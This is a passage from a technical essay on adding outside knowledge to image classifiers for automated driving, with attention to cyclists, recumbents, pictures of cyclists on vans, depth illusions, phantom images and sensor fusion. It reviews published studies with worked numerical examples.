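*ConceptFactory* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer way to connect an object's parts with what people can do with them. Its library has 263 templates for common arrangements of simple shapes. A person chooses a template for each part of a 3D model and adjusts the template's measurements until it fits. For each template, programmers specify once where a hand could hold or move such a part, and the software copies this information to every object that contains the template.

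The researchers described 4,380 objects from 39 categories with about 39,000 fitted templates, or roughly nine per object. An automatic fitting tool cut the time per object from about ten minutes to seven. At that rate, describing the whole collection would take more than 500 hours.

Sun and colleagues tested their labels by using them to train programs that divide objects into parts, estimate the parts' positions, or control a robot that handles the objects. They report that the labels were comparable to or better than conventional ones. A person chose the templates, so this doesn't show that a program can work out the parts of an unfamiliar object. The approach might suit recumbents, which have mostly the same parts as ordinary bicycles in a different arrangement, but the program would still have to find those parts in a photograph.

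The benefit of knowledge is hard to separate from the benefit of data here, because a fact about handles produces labels for thousands of objects, and a network then learns from those labels.

A network can also learn about parts without outside knowledge. Salay and Czarnecki describe a bird classifier that stores typical fragments of its training photographs for each species, then compares a new photograph with them. This classifier is easier to check because a bird expert can inspect the fragments and judge whether they indicate the species. However, the fragments are still based on how the birds in the training set look.

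### Named attributes, and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes from an image, then computes the class from those predictions alone. To train one, people usually label each picture with its attributes as well as its class. A very small model for cyclists might estimate the probability that a person is seated on the machine, that the feet are on pedals, and that the machine has a motor. It could then compute:

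score = 4 × seated + 4 × feet on pedals − 4 × motor − 5

The model answers Cyclist if the score is above zero. With invented probabilities, it might give these results:

| Picture | Seated | Feet on pedals | Motor | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider on a recumbent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Cyclist |
| Person walking a bicycle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −4.2 | Not a cyclist |
| Another person walking a bicycle, misread | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Cyclist |
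| The misread picture after a person sets "feet on pedals" to 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | −2.2 | Not a cyclist |

As the last two rows show, the main attraction of the design is that a developer can see which attribute caused the mistake and correct it, which is hard to do with an ordinary network. But the first stage still finds each attribute by appearance, so it can make the same errors as any other appearance-based classifier.

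The attributes may also carry information that their names don't suggest. Suppose the model gives "feet on pedals" a probability of 0.93 when the ground is a road and 0.88 when it is a pavement. Both values mean that the feet are very probably on pedals. But if the second stage computes 100 × (feet on pedals − 0.905), the result is 2.5 for the road and −2.5 for the pavement, so the class depends on the ground even though no attribute describes it.

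Researchers call this leakage. It can arise when both stages are trained together to get the class right, because any number that helps predict the class lowers the penalty, whatever attribute it is labelled with. It can also occur when the stages are trained separately, because a probability can happen to vary with the background.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each attribute to yes or no before computing the class. Three attributes then allow only 2³ = 8 combinations, and the model must give the same answer for every picture with the same combination. If the attributes are "seated", "feet on pedals" and "has a motor", a cyclist coasting with both feet off the pedals has the same combination as a person in a hand-pushed wheelchair, and the model can't separate them unless someone adds another attribute.

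Attribute labels are also extra data. If 10,000 pictures each have three attribute labels, people have supplied 30,000 labels that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. A fair comparison would train the ordinary classifier to predict the same attributes without forcing it to base the class on them. Another check is to replace the attributes with meaningless ones. If accuracy stays the same, the meaning of the original attributes wasn't responsible for that accuracy.

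### Descriptions written by a language model

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, got attributes without asking people to label any pictures. They used CLIP, the network trained on images and captions. CLIP measures how well a text matches an image, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. Menon and Vondrick added descriptions to the names. They prompted GPT-3, an early large language model, to list the visual features that would distinguish each class in a photograph, such as a tiger's stripes and claws.

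The score of a class is its average match over all its descriptions:

s(c, x) = [φ(d₁, x) + φ(d₂, x) + … + φ(dₙ, x)] / n

Here x is the picture, c is the class, d₁ to dₙ are the descriptions of that class, and φ is CLIP's measure of how well a description matches the picture. Each description contains the name of the class because words such as "long" are relative, so a tail that is long for a mouse would be short for an elephant.

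On ImageNet, the descriptions raised accuracy from 58.46 to 62.97 percent for the smallest version of CLIP tested and from 72.97 to 76.16 percent for the largest. They helped less with bird species, where gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

Menon and Vondrick also tested CLIP on two things that became well known only after its training, the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. They mixed a few pictures of each into 50,000 others. CLIP found all of them when given descriptions, but when given only the names it found no pictures of Wordle and just one of the ship, in which the ship's name was visible on its side. This is fairly direct evidence that added knowledge helps, since CLIP had little chance to learn what these names referred to, but the test used no more than ten pictures of each.

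People can also edit the descriptions. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier missed many weddings from other cultures. When Menon and Vondrick added other clothing, such as a kimono or a dashiki, the classifier recognized far more of these weddings. For recumbents, developers could try adding "legs stretched out in front" to the descriptions of a cyclist.

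Some descriptions were useless or wrong. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit, which no photograph shows. It also described the Vespa, a motor scooter, as a wasp, because "vespa" is Italian for "wasp". CLIP made mistakes too. Its ten best matches for a lion with "tawny or golden fur" included two Chow Chow dogs.

### Random words work about as well

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, questioned whether the content of the descriptions had caused the improvement. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words and strings of characters, so that a class might become "waffle, which has foot loud". They tested this and several other changes on eight collections of images:

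| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

Random text did as well as real descriptions. Roth and colleagues think that most of the gain comes from averaging. The match between a picture and a text depends partly on quirks of the wording, which tend to cancel out when many versions are averaged. If the quirks of 30 versions were independent and equally large, averaging would shrink their effect by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. In practice, the versions all share the class name, so their quirks are not independent, but averaging should still help.

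The researchers tested this explanation by using the best-matching description of each class instead of the average. If the content mattered most, one apt description should be enough. But accuracy over eleven collections fell from 56.05 to 54.74 percent, slightly below the 55.01 percent for class names alone.

Part of the original gain also came from a low baseline. Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before the class name, as CLIP's developers had recommended. This raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet without descriptions from the original 58.46 percent to 62.01 percent. Adding descriptions then improved accuracy by only about one point.

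The last row of the table shows that the descriptions do affect CLIP's classifications, since descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points compared with the right ones. But the right descriptions helped no more than random text did.

GPT-3's descriptions did not help CLIP with unusual photographs, where one would expect knowledge to help most. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, CLIP scored 29.63 percent with names alone, 29.19 percent with GPT-3's descriptions and 31.52 percent with random text. This result counts against the idea that a list of features is enough to help a classifier recognize unusual members of a class.

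A simpler kind of knowledge worked better. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name what all the classes in a collection had in common, then put this before each class name, as in "a photo of a food". This raised CLIP's average accuracy to 58.96 percent without any descriptions. The added word can clarify which sense of an ambiguous class name is meant, such as whether "boxer" is a dog or an athlete. But CLIP was slightly more accurate on birds when they were labelled as food than when they were labelled as birds, so the meaning of the added word can't explain every result.

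Roth and colleagues also suggest that CLIP may treat a text partly as an unordered bag of words. If so, "a person beside a bicycle" and "a person on a bicycle" would match much the same pictures, and descriptions would do little to help CLIP distinguish people walking bicycles from people riding them.

### Taking away the class name

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, replied that the test with random words couldn't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of averaging, because every text still contained the class name. When they removed the name, random descriptions gave 0.08 percent accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, while descriptions from a language model gave 11.65 percent. The language model's descriptions therefore contained knowledge that CLIP could use, though far less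 than the name alone, which gave 61.87 percent.

Ma and colleagues then selected better descriptions. Their method uses the class names to find the three most likely classes for a picture, then picks descriptions that match one of these classes better than the other two in a sample of training pictures. For example, "sailing through the air" helps to tell an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" does not.

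With selected descriptions, accuracy without names in the final step reached 50.10 percent, but names had already been used to narrow 1,000 classes to three. The random descriptions were evidently tested without such a shortlist, since guessing among three likely classes would have given far more than 0.08 percent. The difference between 11.65 and 50.10 percent therefore doesn't measure the quality of the descriptions alone.

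The selection also used labelled pictures. In one test on birds, accuracy rose from 54.00 percent with five sample pictures per species to 55.82 percent with twenty, so some of the benefit came from data. Ma and colleagues also applied their selection to a pool of random descriptions, with the class name included once:

| Collection | Name only | Selected from random descriptions | Selected from a language model's descriptions |
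|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 62.81% | 66.12% | 67.07% |
| Textures | 43.09% | 44.73% | 46.97% |
| Birds | 51.69% | 52.31% | 53.45% |

Random descriptions gave more than three quarters of the gain on flowers, but less than half on textures and birds. The remaining gain of one to two points is a better estimate of what the language model's knowledge added. This estimate may still be slightly too high, because the researchers reported each method's result at the class-name weighting that worked best for it.

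CLIP and GPT-3 are now old. Newer vision-language models include a language model, so they no longer need a separate list of descriptions. But their mistakes with five-legged pumas show that having the knowledge doesn't ensure that they attend to the right part of the picture.

### Knowledge graphs and hierarchies of classes

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "a limousine is a car". Many links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, are of this kind and form a hierarchy. In *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023) used this hierarchy to grade classifiers' mistakes. They collected up to about 50 web pictures for each of several kinds of cat and checked whether a wrong answer was a "sibling" of the right one, meaning that both have the same parent in WordNet, as two breeds of domestic cat do.

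The share of mistakes that are siblings of the correct category can show that one classifier makes more reasonable mistakes than another, but the samples were too small to show this reliably. EfficientNet was right on 98 percent of the pictures of Persian cats and ResNet50 on 92 percent. All of EfficientNet's mistakes were siblings, compared with 25 percent of ResNet50's. If there were 50 pictures, EfficientNet made one mistake and ResNet50 made four, one of which was a sibling.

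Lymperaiou and colleagues suspect that classifiers confuse similar classes because they lack outside knowledge. Their test can't confirm this, because they used WordNet only to choose and grade the classes and didn't give its facts to the classifiers. The distance between two classes in a hierarchy is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is to confuse them, since confusing close classes such as cyclist and pedestrian can matter a great deal in automated driving.

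Many such facts are missing from existing collections of knowledge. Chiatti and colleagues examined twelve collections and found that none fully covered any of the kinds of knowledge they needed. Wikidata listed the dimensions of some chairs but not of fire extinguishers. WebChild, which gathers everyday facts automatically from the web, included the false claim that humans have snouts, which would make it harder for a system relying on it to recognize people.

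Adding the missing facts would probably help with some tasks. Chiatti and colleagues cite a 2017 study of questions about photographs. The words in the photographs' detailed labels could supply 40 percent of the answers, and adding facts from three knowledge collections raised the share to almost 80 percent. But answering many questions about a picture takes more than naming the objects in it, so the gain for recognition is likely to be smaller.

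### Learning from human judgements of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave networks knowledge about classes by using people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, rather than written information. Mahner and colleagues had used the same task to compare people with networks. The choices reflect how people group things. People group lizards with other animals, for instance, but one ordinary image network represented lizards with numbers close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

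The researchers first adjusted a large image network, the teacher, to predict people's choices. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 66.7 percent that disagreement among people allows. They then had the teacher judge many sets of three ImageNet pictures and trained other networks, the students, to reproduce its judgements.

For each set, the teacher computes how similar the pictures in each pair are, and a softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. If a lizard and a snake have a similarity of 2, the lizard and a leaf 1, and the snake and the leaf 0.5, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The penalty for the student is:

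penalty = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A student that gives the same pairs probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, and so groups the lizard with the leaf, has a penalty of about 0.35. Matching the teacher exactly would reduce it to zero.

The researchers compared the original and retrained networks with new choices made by 473 people. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the retrained networks 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority 62 percent of the time. The retrained networks could agree with the majority more often than individuals did because they had learned something like an average opinion.

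Muttenthaler and colleagues also found gains on ordinary recognition tasks:

| Test | What made it difficult | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ten collections, four networks | Only one labelled example per class | Better in 32 of 40 cases |
| BREEDS, four tests | Training and test pictures showed different subgroups of the same class | Better for every network on every test |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify | Better for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

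BREEDS is the closest of these to the recumbent problem, since a similar test for cyclists would train a network on ordinary bicycles and test it on recumbents. The results suggest that a network can handle unfamiliar members of a class better if its internal representations group things more as people do. This knowledge changed the network itself, so it adds no slow reasoning step to classification.

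It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from people's judgements. The students received extra training and copied a large network that may have been better to begin with, and either could improve accuracy without any human data. The table compares the same networks before and after retraining, so the differences include all of these effects. To isolate the effect of the judgements, one would train a student in the same way on the teacher's similarities from before its adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed people cases in which a retrained network and an unaligned one disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the retrained network. This supports the claim that people's judgements made the network more like people, but it doesn't show that they made it more accurate.

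Training a network to match people's similarity judgements could even make it less accurate on some look-alikes. The network might also learn people's tendency to liken a cow-shaped mug to a cow, and might then place a picture of a cyclist closer to a real cyclist. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge more generally that human judgement has flaws that a technical system shouldn't always copy.

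## Adding knowledge of depth, motion and surroundings

Knowledge of parts, function and attributes doesn't help much with the cyclist pictured on a van, which differs from a real cyclist mainly in how it sits in the world. The pictured cyclist lies in the plane of the van door, moves rigidly with the van, never pedals and touches no road. A car can check each of these facts, but each check has a weakness:

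| Fact about the picture | What can supply it | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It lies in the plane of the door | Lidar, or two cameras side by side | The van is too far away to measure the difference |
| It moves rigidly with the van | Several video frames | The car, the van and a real cyclist all travel at the same speed |
| It never pedals | Video of the legs | A real cyclist is coasting |
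| It touches no road | The camera's height and the position of the wheels in the image | Something hides the wheels, or the road isn't level |

### Measuring the picture

Two cameras side by side record a nearby object at slightly different positions in their images. The difference, called disparity, gives the distance:

disparity = focal length × distance between the cameras / distance to the object

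Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart. A van door 20 metres away has a disparity of 300/20, or 15 pixels, and so does the cyclist pictured on it. A real cyclist riding 2 metres behind the van would have a disparity of 300/18, or 16.7 pixels. The difference of 1.7 pixels is easy to measure. If the van is 60 metres away, the difference shrinks to less than 0.2 pixels, and the car may have to get closer before it can tell the picture from a real cyclist.

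With a single moving camera, the software can make a similar comparison over time. If the car gets 5 metres closer to the van, the distance to the door falls from 20 to 15 metres, and both the door and the picture on it grow by 33 percent in the image. A real cyclist 2 metres behind the van, travelling at the van's speed, would go from 18 to 13 metres away and grow by 38 percent. But if the car follows the van at a constant distance, neither grows in the image, and the software has to use other movement, such as turning pedals or a slight sway.

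Using the last fact in the table requires only one image and some geometry. In their work on driving datasets, Braun and colleagues suggest checking that pedestrians and riders stand on the ground and have a plausible height. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a level road, and the pictured cyclist is 1.2 metres tall, with wheels 0.8 metres above the road. At 20 metres, the wheels appear 35 pixels below the horizon. A point on the road at that height in the image would be 43 metres away, and a cyclist who looked this big at 43 metres would be nearly 2.6 metres tall. The software could reject the figure for that reason alone. However, if the same picture were lower on the van, with the wheels 0.4 metres above the road, the calculation would give a believable height of 1.64 metres.

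These checks require knowing that cyclists are solid, ride on the ground and come in a limited range of sizes, but they don't require a definition of a cyclist. This knowledge is more about physical objects than about cycling.

### Depth guessed from one photograph

Some networks estimate the distance of everything in a scene from a single photograph. They learn to rely on features that usually indicate depth, such as shading and perspective, and a good picture of a cyclist has both. A depth network used to check whether a classifier has mistaken a picture for a real object can therefore make the same mistake.

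In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from almost 3,000 scenes. Printed pictures and videos replayed on screens easily misled the single-photograph networks. Methods that match two camera views had trouble with other things, especially glass and mirrors. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) also describes 26 scenes, with true depth measured by lidar, in which flat patterns such as apparent holes in a wall mislead single-photograph networks.

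The surroundings can also affect how a network judges depth. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that create an impression of depth on a flat or gently curved surface. They made four crops of each photograph, centred on the illusion. In one example, a depth network correctly treated a painted stretch of road as flat when given the whole scene, but predicted a solid obstacle when given only the crop.

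To measure such errors without knowing the true distances, Nguyen and colleagues looked for bends in the predicted surface. Across a flat surface, disparity changes at a constant rate, so three evenly spaced points might have disparities of 15.0, 15.2 and 15.4. The first plus the last, minus twice the middle one, is zero. If the network predicts that the middle point sticks out, with a disparity of 16.7, the result is −3.0. They combined the largest bends into a score, which was about 861 for an illusion and 54 for an edited version of the scene without it. The crop and the surroundings were the same in both versions, so the painted texture must have caused most of the false depth. A second score, for how much the prediction changed between the full view and the crop, was about five times higher with the illusion.

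Both teams corrected the networks using the knowledge that a picture lies on the surface around it. Yao and colleagues fitted a plane to the surface next to each illusion and used it to correct the depth labels in their training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to continue the surrounding surface across the illusion without changing its predictions for the rest of the scene. They marked by hand both the illusions and any real people or objects in front of them. Without those markings, the same rule could wrongly place a real cyclist on the surface of the van behind them.

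Yao and colleagues also had a vision-language model help decide which depth estimate to trust in each part of an image. They instructed it about materials that cause trouble for two cameras, such as glass and reflective surfaces, so that knowledge of what things are made of could correct a measurement. They report better results than earlier methods, but they also trained their system on illusions, so the improvement doesn't come from the language model's knowledge alone. That knowledge may not be needed for the van at all. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, in Yao's results, ordinary matching of two views already did very well on flat, richly textured pictures, and the added knowledge was mainly useful for mirrors.

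### When the camera and the lidar disagree

If depth measurements can show that the picture is flat, perhaps cars need better sensors rather than concepts. MIT Technology Review drew roughly this conclusion from the photograph of the van and recommended a mix of sensors, because each compensates for weaknesses in the others. For example, lidar works in glare and low light but can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

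This is largely right for the pictured cyclist. At close range, lidar measures the door as a flat panel with no cyclist in front of it. But a person walking a bicycle is as solid as a person riding one, about the same size and on the same road, so lidar alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The changing labels before the Tempe crash also suggest this.

Lidar measurements may still make it possible to distinguish a person riding a bicycle from one walking beside it. On a typical bicycle, the lower pedal comes within about 10 centimetres of the road, while a walker's shoe touches it. If the lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring lines are also about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so the gap under the rider's shoe is barely measurable. It would be easier to check whether the body is above the bicycle or beside it, or whether the legs are stepping or turning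 pedals. Lidar supplies better evidence for these checks, but a program still needs knowledge of what riding involves, or learned visual features that stand in for it, to connect that evidence with the class.

Lidar can correct a camera that is fooled by the picture on a van, but lidar can also be wrong. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* gives the example of exhaust fumes on a cold day, which may look like a solid object in lidar data. A camera image easily clears up the confusion.

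A car therefore can't simply trust one sensor over the other. It could brake if either of them reports something in the way, or only if both do. Neither rule works in all of these cases:

| What is there | Camera reports a cyclist or other obstacle | Lidar reports a separate solid object | Brake if either does | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist in daylight | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
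| A cyclist pictured on a van | Yes | No | False alarm | Right |
| Exhaust fumes | No | Yes | False alarm | Right |
| A cyclist in the dark | No | Yes | Right | Misses the cyclist |

(The van itself is solid, of course, and the car has to keep its distance from it in any case.)

The fumes and the cyclist in the dark produce the same pair of sensor reports, so no rule that receives only those reports can get both cases right. The software needs more information, such as whether there was enough light for the camera to show a person, or whether the object is coming out of a tailpipe. Either would be a reason to trust one sensor over the other in that case.

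A solid object blocks laser light and leaves an empty region behind it in the lidar data, like a shadow. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) uses this to test whether an object in the data is really there. The test was right 94 percent of the time on false objects that the researchers had added to the data. It might also work on thin fumes, which would let some of the light through, but the reported accuracy is only for the added objects. The test also wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of normal cases. At that rate, it would flag three or four of the genuine objects in a street scene with 50, which is too many if the car ignores whatever fails the test.

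### Projected images

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020) examines how driver-assistance systems respond to projected images, which it calls phantoms. The later conference version of the same title (2020) covers two commercial systems, the one in a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian who was only a projection on the road, and the Mobileye gave false notifications about projected road signs.

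The Tesla had radar as well as cameras, so it's not obvious why the image's lack of depth didn't prevent the error. According to a university statement in Power Systems Design, the researchers believe that the manufacturer had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats a flat image as real even though its depth sensors could show that it is flat. This is a guess from outside the company, but such a policy would make sense because radar mainly detects metal, so a weak radar signal is poor evidence that no pedestrian is there. Ignoring every person without a strong radar signal would be much more dangerous than sometimes braking for a picture.

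The researchers therefore built a detector that needs only a camera. An early version judged an object by its context, surface and reflected light, and the conference version added depth. Four small networks each receive a different part of the evidence:

| Network | What it receives | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the object itself masked out | Whether such an object belongs in this place |
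| Surface | The object in full colour | Whether its surface is realistic, or shows bricks or leaves, for example |
| Light | The brightness of the object | Whether it is lit in a normal way |
| Depth | How the image moves between frames | Whether the parts of the scene are at different distances |

Another network combines their outputs. In tests on road signs, the detector caught 99.4 percent of the phantoms without flagging any real signs. A single network trained to do the whole job caught 97.6 percent under the same condition, so it missed four times as many. All four networks together did better than any smaller combination, though adding a network didn't always improve the result.

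Dividing the evidence seems to have helped, but the comparison wasn't quite equal. The context network had its own training set of about 20,000 pictures, which the single network didn't have. The phantoms in the training and test pictures also came from the same drives past nine surfaces, so the scores could be higher than they would be in new places. Zero false alarms in a few thousand pictures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 2,500 of the test pictures showed real signs, for instance, the true rate could still be about one in 800, and a car passes many signs.

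It is also unclear how well the detector would work on the van. It was trained on signs projected at night, whereas the cyclist is printed on a smooth metal door and reflects daylight like any other paint, so the light and surface networks would have few cues to use. The depth and context networks look more promising, but they would need training on images of vehicles with people pictured on them.

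Later tests don't settle how well the newest cars cope. *bAdvertisement* (2022) found that commercial driver-assistance systems ignored the colour and surroundings of road signs. *PHANTOM* (2025) found that flat images drawn in perspective still misled object detectors in simulations, but it didn't test the complete systems of cars on sale. The commercial results are poor evidence about a car bought in 2026 because they are at least four years old and manufacturers may have changed their software since.

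### What surroundings can and cannot settle

Surroundings help identify an object because certain things tend to occur together. A blurred shape between two wheels is more likely to be a bicycle frame than a garden gate, and a bicycle is more likely on a street than in a swimming pool. Software can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the evidence from the object itself, as in the example of the five-legged animals.

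Suppose the object's appearance favours a cyclist by 200 to 1. On a city street, where perhaps 100 cyclist-like shapes are real cyclists for each one that isn't, the odds of a cyclist become 20,000 to 1. On a motorway, where bicycles are forbidden, the odds before looking might be 1 to 1,000, and the object's appearance raises them to 200 to 1,000, a probability of about 17 percent. A classifier that picks the likelier answer will therefore reject the cyclist.

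If the object is a cyclist who took a wrong turn, this mistake could kill them. The calculation is correct if its inputs are, but a 17 percent chance that a person is on the motorway is more than enough reason to slow down. It is safer to use knowledge of surroundings to adjust a probability, which the car then weighs against the possible harm, than to use it to remove an object from the list. Real objects do turn up in odd places, as when a road worker holds up a stop sign in the middle of a lane. The phantom detector's context network learned to treat a sign there as unlikely, though the other three networks might correct it.

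A real cyclist riding close behind the van appears against its door, with the same edges on all sides as a cyclist pictured on the door. A program that learned to reject any cyclist framed by a vehicle would therefore ignore a person directly in front of the car. The surroundings can suggest that a cyclist is a picture, but the program needs information about depth or contact with the road to confirm it.

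Image networks can use backgrounds as shortcuts, as with the camera traps, so some researchers have tried to supply context from outside the images. In *Context-driven Visual Object Recognition based on Knowledge Graphs*, Monka, Halilaj and Rettinger (2022) recorded visual, taxonomic and functional facts about each class in a knowledge graph. A drum, for example, looks like a barrel, belongs with the violin as a musical instrument, and is similar to a hammer in that both involve hitting. The researchers then trained image networks to represent related classes in similar ways. In some versions, the graph alone determined which classes should be similar, while in others the program adjusted those similarities as it learned from the images.

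They trained on a small subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and compared eight versions with the same network without a graph. The changes are in percentage points:

| Test pictures | Accuracy without a graph | Worst change | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training pictures | 58.6% | −19.6 | +1.3 |
| New photographs of the same classes | 43.0% | −13.7 | +2.3 |
| Sketches | 20.3% | −8.8 | +0.2 |
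| Art and cartoons | 4.3% | −2.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.2% | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The largest gain, 2.3 points, came from a test of 1,000 photographs, ten per class. That is 23 more correct answers from the best of eight versions, a difference that could easily be luck. The graph made almost no difference on ImageNet-A.

The losses are clearer. The version that performed worst used only the taxonomy, with similarities fixed in advance. In a related test with ten classes, the same approach lowered accuracy by about 30 points for cats and deer but hardly changed it for dogs and horses. Monka and colleagues explain that accuracy can drop sharply if the graph forces dissimilar classes together. When the program could adjust the similarities to the images, these losses disappeared, along with most of the graph's influence.

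These facts concern classes in general and have little to do with where a particular object is. A graph might include the fact that cyclists ride on roads, but the software would still have to determine whether a particular cyclist is on one. Monka and colleagues also warn that relationships learned from scenes may hold only for a particular dataset.

### Reasoning about a cyclist who is out of sight

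Some knowledge about the world concerns what happens between one image and the next. If a van drives in front of a cyclist, the cyclist is still on the road but hidden from the camera, so a classifier that treats each frame separately cannot classify the cyclist. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, wrote rules that let a program infer where a hidden road user has gone. The 2022 proposal for a slow reasoner cites their work as a source of commonsense reasoning.

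Their program looks for the best explanation of what the detector reports, a kind of reasoning called abduction. One of their worked examples has a car that passes behind a bus:

1. The program has been following the car and the bus. For time point 235, it predicts where each should be from its earlier movement.
2. The detector finds the bus, a person and four traffic lights, but no car.
3. The car's predicted position overlaps the detected bus by only about 3 percent, and a car can't turn into a bus, so the program doesn't match the two. It puts the car's track on hold.
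4. A track on hold needs an explanation. Either the detector missed the car, or the car is behind something.
5. The car's predicted position overlaps that of the bus, and both were visible until now. The program infers that the car is hidden behind the bus and still exists.
6. At time point 268, the detector finds a car again. Since the program has a hidden car on record, it resumes the old track and doesn't start a new one.

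The same steps would work for a cyclist behind a van, and the inference can be useful while the road user is still hidden. In another example, a turning car hides a second car at time point 179. The second car had been moving at about 4.7 pixels per time point in the image, so the program predicts that it will reappear at time point 202, 107 pixels further to the right. Another rule issues a warning if a hidden road user is likely to come out in front of the vehicle, so that the vehicle can slow down in time.

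Suchan and colleagues tested the tracking on KITTI, a standard collection of driving videos, with and without this reasoning. The usual accuracy measure subtracts three kinds of error from a perfect score:

tracking accuracy = 1 − (missed objects + false positives + identity switches) / number of real objects

The counts are totals over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the program confuses one object with another or treats a returning object as new.

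| | Missed | False positives | Identity switches | Tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, without reasoning | 11,182 | 785 | 1,097 | 45.7% |
| Cars, with reasoning | 10,439 | 1,311 | 165 | 50.5% |
| Pedestrians, without reasoning | 6,119 | 1,261 | 539 | 28.7% |
| Pedestrians, with reasoning | 5,477 | 1,899 | 115 | 32.6% |

The reasoning removed 85 percent of the identity switches for cars and 79 percent for pedestrians, as one would expect from a program that keeps track of hidden objects. It also produced more false positives, perhaps because some hidden objects had moved elsewhere. On videos of crowds filmed from slightly above, where few people disappear completely, tracking accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

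These gains are relative to a deliberately simple tracker that matches objects by position without comparing their appearance. A modern tracker might already avoid many of these mistakes without explicit rules. The tests measured how well the program followed objects, not whether its warnings would prevent collisions.

The program also slows sharply as the number of overlapping objects grows. With ten heavily overlapping objects, it took about 31 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for live video. With 50 it took half a second, and with 100 about four seconds. It was easily fast enough for the ordinary scenes in KITTI, but might be too slow for a crowded junction.

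The rules also depend on the detector's labels, since the program matches a detection to a track only if their types agree. If the detector labels someone walking a bicycle as a pedestrian in one frame and as a cyclist in the next, the program could lose track of them unless its programmers allowed for that change.

If a van had a picture of a cyclist on it, the program would follow the picture as a cyclist for as long as the detector labelled it one. Suchan and colleagues' rules can already express that one thing is part of another, or that it is growing in the image. A programmer could use these relations to add a rule that a figure is probably a picture if it stays within the outline of a vehicle and always grows and shrinks in proportion to it. The rule would have to apply only after the distance to the van had changed enough, because a real cyclist keeping pace with the van and the vehicle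 carrying the camera would pass the same test.

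## Combining a fast visual classifier with slower reasoning

A car needs extra time to check whether a cyclist is only a picture on a van, or whether someone's feet are on the pedals, and most cyclists don't require these checks. In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki propose running them only when a fast classifier is unsure and the car has time for them. The idea comes from a psychological account in which people always form a quick judgement and replace it through slower reasoning only if the case seems difficult or new, which they are less likely to do when they feel confident.

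### The procedure applied to a person walking a bicycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a person is walking a bicycle 60 metres ahead of it. The probabilities below come from the paper, and the other details are invented.

1. The program cuts the person and the bicycle out of the camera image and normalizes the result, which means converting it to a description that doesn't change with the viewpoint or the light.
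2. A fast classifier compares this description with typical examples of each class. It gives Cyclist a probability of 0.55, Pedestrian 0.40 and Car 0.05.
3. The program checks whether this result is good enough. It isn't, because two classes are close together.
4. The program checks the time. The car won't reach the person for six seconds, so it can wait. If the person had stepped out from behind a parked car, the program would have to use the uncertain result as it stands.
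5. A slow reasoner forms rival hypotheses, here that the person is riding the bicycle or walking it.
6. The reasoner puts yes-or-no queries to the image, such as whether both feet are on the ground. Fast classifiers answer them. If an answer is uncertain, the reasoner can examine it in the same way, for instance by checking whether a dark patch is a shoe.
7. The reasoner revises the class. If it is still unsure and time remains, it goes back to step 5.

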